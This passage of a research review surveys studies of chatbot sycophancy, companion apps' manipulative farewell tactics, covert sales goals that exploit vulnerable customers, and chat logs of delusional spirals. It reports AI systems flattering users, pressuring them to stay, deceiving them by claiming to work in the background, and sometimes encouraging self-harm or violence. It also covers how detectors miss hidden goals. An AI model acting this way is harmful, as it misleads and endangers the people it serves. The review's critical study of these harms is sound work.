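| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The figures are differences between people who received support and people who received criticism. All are statistically significant, but the effects were much smaller when people discussed their own lives. That is unsurprising, since someone who has just read about a stranger's quarrel has little information besides the reply.

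Based on the published confidence interval (−0.75 to −0.22), flattery in the live chat reduced willingness to make amends by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. In a random pair with one person from each group, the flattered person would be less willing to make amends about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had made no difference. The effect on how much people felt they were in the right was more than twice as large.

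The first experiment also varied the tone, giving some participants a warm, chatty reply and others a neutral, machine-like one with the same content. Tone had no detectable effect on either rating, so making a chatbot sound colder would probably not help if it still agreed with users.

In the second experiment, half the participants believed a person had written the reply, although a model had written all of them. They trusted the reply more, thought it was better and were more willing to return to its author than participants who knew it came from an AI. But the supportive reply influenced both groups about equally. With roughly 200 people in each combination of reply and label, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but it gives little reason to hope that an "AI-generated" label would protect people.

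Participants in the live chat preferred the flattering chatbot to the critical one. They rated its answers 9% higher in quality, and their trust in its competence and morals was 8% and 9% higher. They also rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. This fits Claude's feedback data, where users gave risky conversations above-average approval.

The flattering chatbot seldom brought up the other person, which may be one reason users were less willing to make amends. In the live chat, it asked the user to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies.

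### Opinions, number puzzles and code

Flattery could also make people surer of beliefs unrelated to their own behaviour. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, using four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the reverse effect. Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and those that challenged them as highly biased.

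Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts in the chatbot's replies made people's views more extreme, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. This agrees with the *Science* experiment, in which tone made no difference. It also implies that a developer could remove the compliments and leave the more harmful one-sided facts in place.

A puzzle experiment isolates how one-sided evidence can mislead even a careful thinker. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, start from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

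p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀)

Batista and Griffiths model a user who has seen one piece of evidence and then sees a second. The user gives more weight to hypotheses that would have made the second piece likely. This leads towards the truth if the evidence comes from the real world, but a sycophantic chatbot picks evidence to fit the user's current guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over all the guesses users might make, belief in each hypothesis then stays exactly where it was after the first piece of evidence. Users as a group learn nothing, even though each becomes more confident after seeing one fitting example after another.

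Suppose a user is trying to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, using numbers up to 100, and is choosing between "even numbers rising by two" and "any three even numbers". The first rule allows 48 sequences and the second 125,000. If the user thinks examples are picked at random from the sequences the true rule allows, seeing 8-10-12 raises the odds of the narrow rule over the broad one by a factor of about 2,600. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because the user had just proposed the narrow rule, the sequence is no evidence of which rule is true.

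Batista and Griffiths gave this puzzle to 557 people, with "all three numbers are even" as the true rule. Participants started from 2-4-6, stated a guess and their confidence in it, and received two further sequences from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The chatbot behaved in one of five ways:

| The chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
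| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the user enthusiastically | 11.8% | not given here |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using ordinary GPT-5.1 found the rule about as rarely as those using a version instructed to confirm their guesses. People shown random sequences found it nearly five times as often, because the sequences kept contradicting their theories. Their confidence also fell sharply, which was appropriate because most of the theories were wrong. Enthusiastic praise did not cause the poor results, since the group that received it found the rule about twice as often as the group with the ordinary chatbot. Batista and Griffiths report no test of that difference, however.

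The difference in how often people discovered the rule when given sequences that fit their theory and when given sequences that contradicted it could easily be chance. Nobody attempted the puzzle without a chatbot. Psychologists have known since 1960 that people on their own mostly test sequences that fit their theory, so the ordinary chatbot may have been no worse than no help. The task also took only about five minutes, and nobody had any stake in the answer.

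The largest effect on performance comes from a very small study, *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), which asked 24 undergraduates to fix two machine-learning programs, each with four deliberate errors. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both chatbots received the same notes on the student's misconceptions, written by another model that had access to the solutions. The highly sycophantic chatbot was instructed to go along with the student, while the other had no such instruction and tended to correct the mistakes.

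With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. With the sycophantic one they achieved 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The difference of about 44 points is significant, but with 24 students it could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 17 to 72 points. Students relied on both chatbots equally often and brought similar numbers of misconceptions to each. They did worse with the sycophantic one because they spent more time following bad advice.

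Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy, and some blamed their own questions for the poor answers. Students also rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. The number of correct beliefs they held about the task did not differ significantly between the chatbots. The less sycophantic chatbot mainly shifted their confidence in the right direction on points where they were initially wrong. Neither chatbot significantly changed their confidence in beliefs that were already correct.

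### What the comparison group decides

The effect of a chatbot's flattery depends on what the user would have had instead. A man who has quarrelled with his sister and talks to a chatbot that takes his side might otherwise have talked to one that blames him, one that stays neutral, or none at all.

The *Science* experiments compared support with blame, so they don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chat, the published percentages imply that flattered participants rated their feeling of being in the right at about 5.2 on average, and criticised participants at about 4.2. If people who talked to nobody would have averaged 5.0, flattery added 0.2 points and criticism removed 0.8. If they would have averaged 4.4, most of the gap came from flattery.

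Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues used a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). It presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people each had one conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one.

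This null result suggests that much of the effect in the *Science* study came from the critical chatbot. It doesn't prove this, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure willingness to make amends in that experiment. Another possibility is that neutral replies already sound like approval, so both groups may have received some flattery, and comparing them would hide its effect.

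A group with no chatbot avoids that problem. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included one in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each person faced ten of these and first said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving little or a lot. They then talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to the final choice.

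The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings. The gap between people who had leaned opposite ways was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot. The gap narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in only one, about as many as chance would produce.

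Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people's views further apart. They were wrong, probably because even a biased adviser can mention something the user had not thought of. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

The more sycophantic version favoured the user's side by 59 percentage points instead of 29, and most of the benefit disappeared. People who used it ended up about as far apart as people who had no chatbot. So a conversation that counts as harmless compared with no advice could still count as harmful compared with better advice.

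The relevant comparison for attributable harm is with a different answer from the chatbot, because the developer could have changed the answer. Comparison with a no-chatbot group addresses the broader question of whether people would be better off without the product. The two comparisons can give opposite results, and a critic and a defender of chatbots could each quote Conlon and Schwardmann accurately.

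The choice of comparison may also explain why experiments disagree about whether users want flattery, since people may like some flattery but tire of too much. Participants in the *Science* study preferred flattery to being told they were wrong. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable.

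### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest of these experiments on flattery, which lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people from a sample chosen to match the US population. Some participants discussed personal matters, such as relationships, careers and everyday habits, with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day. The rest used no chatbot for the study.

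Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot relative to friends and family, with the gap between the two narrowing by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 points versus 5.70). Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation. The second is less certain because it was an exploratory measure rather than one the researchers had set out to test.

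Participants in the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as those in the neutral group. They were no less intellectually humble, no more certain of their views, and no more likely to rate themselves above the average person. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, found inflated self-ratings after brief conversations. The results may differ because the two teams used different comparison groups and topics.

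Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot changed what people expected of others. It made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did, without any of the effort. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and felt slightly less need to discuss it further.

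The three-week trial was still short, and unlike some products, its chatbots did not remember earlier conversations. The only sign in the trial that the effects of flattery might build up over time was that participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot. Their mood and certainty stayed flat or declined slightly.

Other long studies concern chatbot use in general rather than flattery. In a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, which *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises, the assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being.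 Only 439 of its 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and the study did not randomly assign anyone to use the app, so it provides weaker evidence about cause than a three-week randomised experiment.

### From the experiment to ordinary use

The experiments differ in ways that affect how far their results apply outside them:

| Study | Source of the flattery | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
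| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Instructions | Eight exchanges | Stated feelings and intentions |
| Batista and Griffiths | Instructions and default behaviour | About five minutes | Answers to a puzzle |
| Bo and colleagues | Instructions | 10 to 15 minutes | Performance of repaired code |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Instructions and default behaviour | Short chats before decisions | Actual choices |
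| Ibrahim and colleagues, long trial | Instructions | Three weeks | Stated feelings and preferences |

A chatbot instructed to flatter may flatter users more than any normal product does. To check, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversation histories from their live chat and asked each model for the next reply. Both endorsed users at rates close to the flattering chatbot's. The check is helpful but imperfect, because the histories contained the experimental chatbots' earlier replies, which a new model tends to match.

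Conlon and Schwardmann sent opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as is typical of the market, while their extra-sycophantic one was far more so. They also report that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the study by Rathje and colleagues, though more explicitly sycophantic or challenging versions sometimes did. But ordinary GPT-5.1 misled people in the number puzzle without any encouragement. Default behaviour seems to do less harm where the chatbot has useful information to add than where it only supplies examples that fit the user's theory.

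These comparisons cover particular tasks, and a model that gives balanced investment advice may be far more agreeable when asked about a marriage, as Claude was in Anthropic's guidance study.

For a chatbot to flatter them, users also have to reveal what they want to hear. In pilot tests, Bo and colleagues found that the two chatbots behaved alike when students asked open questions such as what was wrong with the code, so the researchers told students to form theories first. Participants in the *Science* study likewise had to describe their side of the conflict. Someone who asks a plain question may get an ordinary answer even from a sycophantic chatbot.

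Intentions are easier to change than conduct. None of the *Science* experiments followed people to see whether they apologised. The closest measure was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict, which nobody received. Among participants who read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who read support. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people's satisfaction with their social lives changed slightly, but the time they spent with others did not change.

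Flattery can affect what people do as well as what they say, since the students using the sycophantic chatbot produced worse code. But the best evidence on choices that people actually made comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that ordinary chatbots did more good than harm on average. The decisions in their study seldom threatened anyone's self-image, and flattery might matter most in decisions that do.

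Even a real change in conduct would not always be harmful. The imagined conflicts came with a public verdict that the user was in the wrong. For the live chat, however, Cheng and colleagues deliberately sought ambiguous conflicts in which either side could have a case, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Some flattered participants may have refused to give an apology they owed, and some criticised participants may have given one they didn't owe, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the difference between the groups.

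Paid volunteers differ from people who go to a chatbot looking for agreement. For the live chat, Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people online and screened out 881 who could not recall a suitable conflict. They chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and afterwards told participants that the chatbot's opinion had been part of the experiment. Real users may be dealing with something as serious as a divorce, and nobody tells them afterwards that the chatbot's support was automatic.

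It is hard to say whether the measured effects are too small or too large for people who seek validation. They may already be so sure of themselves that flattery adds little, but it could affect them more if they return every night and have no friend who would disagree. Cheng and colleagues found that their main effects held across ages, personalities and levels of experience with AI, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly benefited more than others. Neither result covers people in a crisis. OpenAI reports possible psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, and at that rate the three *Science* experiments together would have included about two such people. An experiment large enough to study this group would have to give flattering answers to people who might be delusional, which an ethics board is unlikely to approve.

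## How often chatbots manipulate, and whether it works

Manipulation is harder to identify from a transcript than sycophancy. Anyone who knows that a business plan is poor can see from the transcript that a chatbot flattered its author. But when a shop's chatbot says that a warranty offer ends in ten minutes, the transcript shows the pressure, not whether the deadline was real or whether the shop had told the chatbot to push the sale. It also doesn't show whether the customer bought the warranty because of the deadline or wanted it anyway.

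Researchers can count manipulative tactics using only transcripts and a list of what to look for, but to count manipulated people, they also need evidence of what those people would have done without the tactic.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or invented character. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just said they want to leave, so a reply that tries to keep them goes against their stated wish.

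The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of real conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg". They found farewells in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness app. In an earlier experiment on loneliness, the figure was 11.8%. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

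The main audit used simulated users, although the paper's abstract describes "1,200 real farewells". GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a casual chat with a live app that the public uses. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, starting a new conversation or account each time.

Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics and agreed almost perfectly. Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user with questions, ignored the goodbye, or suggested that the user couldn't leave, for example by describing a character grabbing the user's arm.

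At least one of these tactics appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a public benefit corporation, had none. The published average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%. Both averages weight each app equally, regardless of how many people use it.

The 37.4% is also a share of goodbyes, not of conversations. If 12% to 23% of conversations contain a goodbye, and 37% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply. This estimate is rough because the goodbye rates come largely from other products, and apps may also manipulate users before they try to leave.

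The result also depends on what counts as manipulation. The most common tactic, found in about a third of the manipulative replies, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, with lines such as "You're leaving already?" Friends say this to each other without meaning harm. Without that category, the average would fall to about a quarter of replies. The researchers also chose popular characters at random on three of the apps, and someone who picks a possessive character may want a possessive reply.

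### What kept people in the chat

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

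| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Chatbot hurt by the departure | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

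All five lines kept people in the chat longer. The paper's headline increase of "up to 14×" is in the number of messages sent, and the neutral group sent almost none. The most effective line added about 80 seconds to the chat. In that line, the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing, and users had to send another message to find out what it was.

Participants' ratings linked the hint's effect to curiosity, and linked some of the extra messages after each of the five lines to anger. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the increases. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative line, and in about 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many apologised or reassured the chatbot while doing so.

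This comes close to showing that a tactic overrode someone's judgement, since people kept chatting while insisting that they wanted to go. But the researchers had paid them to take part and told them when to say goodbye, so some may not have minded staying.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so this tactic doesn't depend on a long attachment.

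The line that kept people longest made them no more likely to want to quit than a neutral goodbye did, although they rated it as more manipulative. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore miss the most effective tactic, even though it would notice the crude ones.

Losing a minute and a half is a small harm. It could matter more to a lonely person who goes through this every night, but the experiments did not follow anyone over time.

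### Tactics and changed minds

In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues measured both manipulative tactics and their effects. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, investment and health, with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In the health experiments, participants chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other less likely to cause side effects.

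One group talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as promoting one of the supplements, and was told to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model that had the covert goal but was told not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. At the end, the researchers explained that the organisations and products were fictitious.

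A language model checked the replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It checked only replies about public policy, the topic on which the researchers had validated it. Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a covert goal.

Neither figure is a rate for everyday use, because most people who ask Gemini for help are not talking to a model with a secret aim. The 8.8% may be closer to the rate when a business gives its sales assistant a target, though the topic was politics, not shopping.

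On public policy, both models outperformed the cards on three of the four measures of belief and behaviour, with no significant difference between them, even though the model told to manipulate used more than three times as many cues. If the cues were what changed people's minds, that model should have changed more of them. It did better on at least one measure in each of the other two topics, but the researchers had not counted cues for those topics.

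People were less likely to move towards the model's position if it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it maligned others or made users doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. A model might appeal to fear when a user is already resisting, which would make such appeals look ineffective even if they helped persuade people.

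The study's outcome measures include everyone who changed their mind or behaviour, even those who heard a good argument, so they don't show how many people were manipulated. Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, so a rate measured in one country might be wrong for another.

### Persuasion without manipulation

A chatbot can change minds without using any of these tactics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people, who were not told which they were talking to. On British policy questions, the models were more persuasive than every group of humans. They moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, four of whom were world champions.

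In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, participants gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude, over three times the canvassers' effect. Each figure has a margin of error of about five pence, so the evidence that Claude did better is much stronger than the evidence for any particular multiple.

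This experiment measures how much a chatbot can influence people when someone tells it to, not how often chatbots manipulate users. The researchers had instructed Claude to persuade people with concrete facts about what donations achieve, which is close to rational persuasion, and a donor may be glad to have given. To estimate a rate of manipulation, researchers would also need to know how often someone tells a chatbot to influence people in real use, and how often the chatbot then relies on falsehoods or pressure.

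The experiments suggest that a chatbot could mislead people by calmly listing false statistics, which a classifier looking for guilt trips and false urgency would miss. Persuasion increased with the number of checkable claims, and the models averaged about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, that number fell to about 12, and the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants also seemed unable to tell them apart, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation with how much they thought their partner had made things up.

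When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they found no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Counting the people persuaded on the day would therefore greatly overstate how many stayed persuaded, although someone who talks to a chatbot every day may hear the same argument again.

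### Deception and error in live traffic

None of this research estimates how often general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini manipulate users. The closest figures from live use measure other things.

One of them is a deception rate, which was 1.6% in production traffic in OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.2, according to an anonymous blog post, aieliteworld's *GPT-5.2 "Thinking" Architecture* (2025). A blog is weak evidence for the number, but this one gives a useful example of the model claiming to be working in the background when it was doing nothing.

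A user who believes this may waste an afternoon waiting, but the claim doesn't steer them towards a decision. A companion chatbot that begs a user not to leave may be manipulating them without saying anything that could be shown to be false. A deception rate therefore includes some replies that aren't manipulative and misses some that are.

The GPT-5.2 report also includes tests called Production Benchmarks, but these too use cases that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, and they don't measure rates in live traffic.

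The rate of factual errors is much higher than 1.6%. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows at least one major incorrect claim in 20.6% of replies from GPT-4o and 11.6% from the main GPT-5 model. Most of these could be ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to influence anyone.

The disempowerment study's rates for value judgement and action distortion in Claude's traffic come closer to measuring manipulation, but they include conversations in which Claude used no manipulative tactic.

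### What a classifier would need to see

A classifier can't detect a hidden sales goal without access to the seller's instructions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for chatbots that advise customers on company websites. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's tight finances as the reason.

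Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models on 540 such decisions, each time telling the model to promote the option it would not have chosen. Fourteen did so, while GPT-6.1-sol almost never did. To distinguish exploitation from ordinary sales talk, they compared customers who disclosed a vulnerability with customers who said the opposite. In the nine open models, the sales goal increased how often the model used the customer's situation as leverage by 10.4 percentage points more when money was tight than when it was not, and by 6.7 points more when the customer was anxious than when the customer was calm. These results, too, come from models instructed to promote an option, and the study did not measure how many businesses give such instructions.

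The best detector trained on labelled examples correctly separated exploitative sales pushes from ordinary ones 79% of the time when it saw only the reply and 83% when it also saw the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models given only a prompt were right at most 62% of the time, which is a reason for caution about company studies that rely on prompted models.

The correct label for a reply can depend on the customer's message. The researchers replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, which changed the correct label for 4,226 replies. On these cases, a detector given only the reply did no better than chance, while one also given the message was right 96% of the time.

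But the conversation often doesn't show whether the business wanted the push. When the model was instructed to hide its goal, detectors trained on open sales pushes could barely tell instructed pushes from unprompted ones. Two people who tried to tell them apart in 50 examples were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the detectors on hidden goals as well helped a lot, but an auditor may not know in advance how a business will hide its goal.

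Detectors also missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable. On the open models, they missed 15% to 29% of those cases, compared with 8% to 16% for the matched customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence that comforts someone about money shares most of its words with one that exploits their worry. A prevalence figure based on these detectors could be too low for the people most at risk.

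To estimate how often assistants use such tactics, a classifier would need the whole conversation, the business's instructions, and the answer the model would have given without those instructions. It would sometimes also need outside facts, such as whether the offer really ends in ten minutes. A developer that provides its model to businesses receives the conversation and the instructions, and could generate the other answer by running the question again without the instructions. But Anthropic's published studies of Claude conversations mostly cover its consumer app, where no business has added a sales goal. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register their commercial goals so that an auditor could look them up.

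Even that would count only tactics. To count the people who were manipulated, a company could remove a tactic for a random half of its users and compare what the two groups did afterward. OpenAI ran this kind of test before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but used it to find out which version people liked.

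## Harm recorded outside the chat

Only a developer can compare its users in that way. Everyone else has to look for harm in other sources, such as support groups, psychiatrists' notes, reports from worried friends, and lawsuits. What each source can show depends on how cases reach it.

### Nineteen donated chat histories

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They found these people through a public survey, journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. One user, misled by the chatbot's faulty explanation of physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future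 and decided to notify space agencies. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

After reading samples of the logs, the researchers wrote 28 codes, labels for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as voicing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each code fitted every message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, except for the codes about suicide and violence and a few other codes, which required at least 9.

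For the average participant, 15.5% of the user's messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages. These averages count each participant equally, so they aren't dominated by the one participant who supplied 31% of all the messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy as the researchers define it, but their definition is broad and includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener also does.

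Moore and colleagues checked 20 messages for each code, ten that Gemini had flagged and ten chosen at random. Gemini agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the raters themselves. Its errors were mostly false alarms. It caught 96% of the matches, but only 61% of its flags were correct. On the random messages alone, it caught 76%, and 39% of its flags were correct. The raters accepted 13 of 14 flags for claims of sentience but only 8 of 12 for delusional thinking, so the 21.2% figure for sentience claims is probably more reliable than the 15.5% for delusional thinking.

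For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged. They confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 expressing thoughts of violence against others. The study then looked at how the chatbot responded within the next three messages:

| The chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
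| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The 33.3% figure for encouraging violence is alarming, and at least some of the encouragement was real. One passage of the paper gives 17% instead, probably by confusion with the figure for discouraging violence. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he resurrect her first and then take revenge with her beside him. But the researchers, who had checked the users' messages by hand, did not do the same for all the chatbot's replies. In the validation sample, raters accepted only three of ten flags for encouraging violence. Gemini may have been more accurate on replies to openly violent messages, where encouragement is more likely, but the true share could be well below a third. Only two of the 19 participants wrote five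 or more violent messages, so the figure is also weak evidence of how chatbots behave towards violent users in general.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was over 50% longer. A chatbot's declarations of love may keep users talking, but users who were already in love might have kept writing even if the chatbot had been more reserved.

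These 19 logs show how a spiral develops in far more detail than company statistics do. They can't be used to estimate how common spirals are, because everyone in the sample had reported harm and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion.

The study also can't show which features are dangerous, because it has no comparison group of people who used chatbots in similar ways without coming to harm. Epidemiologists would recruit such a group and run a case-control study. For example, 15 of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least five times. If 40 of 100 equally heavy but unharmed users had done the same, the odds would be 15 to 4 in the harmed group and 40 to 60 in the unharmed group, a ratio of about 5.6. For a rare harm, that would mean romantic talk was associated with roughly 5.6 times the risk. If 79 of the 100 had done it, the ratio would be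 about 1, and romantic talk would be just as common among heavy users who weren't harmed. Even with a comparison group, the study would give only a relative risk, not the number of people harmed.

In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about such experiences and learned details that chat logs may omit. Participants often began with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on grand theories. Some publicised their work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. Participants also described lost sleep, financial losses and strained relationships. Many of them had also donated logs to Moore and colleagues, so the interviews add detail about the consequences but shouldn't be counted as nine additional cases.

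### Psychiatric notes

Medical records also cover people who never join a support group. A team that included the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard studied the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 matching notes about 126 patients.

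Two assessors read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 38 patients had used a chatbot in ways that might have harmed their mental health. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, suicidality or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example as company or for talk therapy.

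The Danish figure of 38 in 53,974 (0.07%) matches OpenAI's weekly rate of possible psychosis or mania only by coincidence. The Danish figure covers psychiatric patients over almost three years and includes several other conditions.

The search missed patients because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. A case entered the notes only if the subject came up and somebody wrote it down. A note that mentioned only "AI" or "Gemini" would also not match the search terms. Østergaard told Aarhus University's *New research* that the team was seeing "only the tip of the iceberg". The number of relevant notes rose over time, but he thinks part of the increase came from staff becoming more aware of the technology.

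The criteria could also include patients whom chatbots did not harm. Patients were counted if they had a delusion about a chatbot or asked one about suicide methods, but the delusion might otherwise have been about something else, and the chatbot might have answered well. The assessors could not know what would have happened without the chatbot. So 38 could be too high a count of patients harmed by chatbots, even if it is too low a count of patients with troubling chatbot use.

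A similar search in the United States shows how much the first of these criteria can matter. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. Three raters read the notes of 73 patients with psychosis whose records mentioned AI. They applied the label "AI psychosis", a media term rather than a diagnosis, to 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it, and the remaining 17 had used AI neutrally. Counting every AI-themed delusion would have doubled the number of cases.

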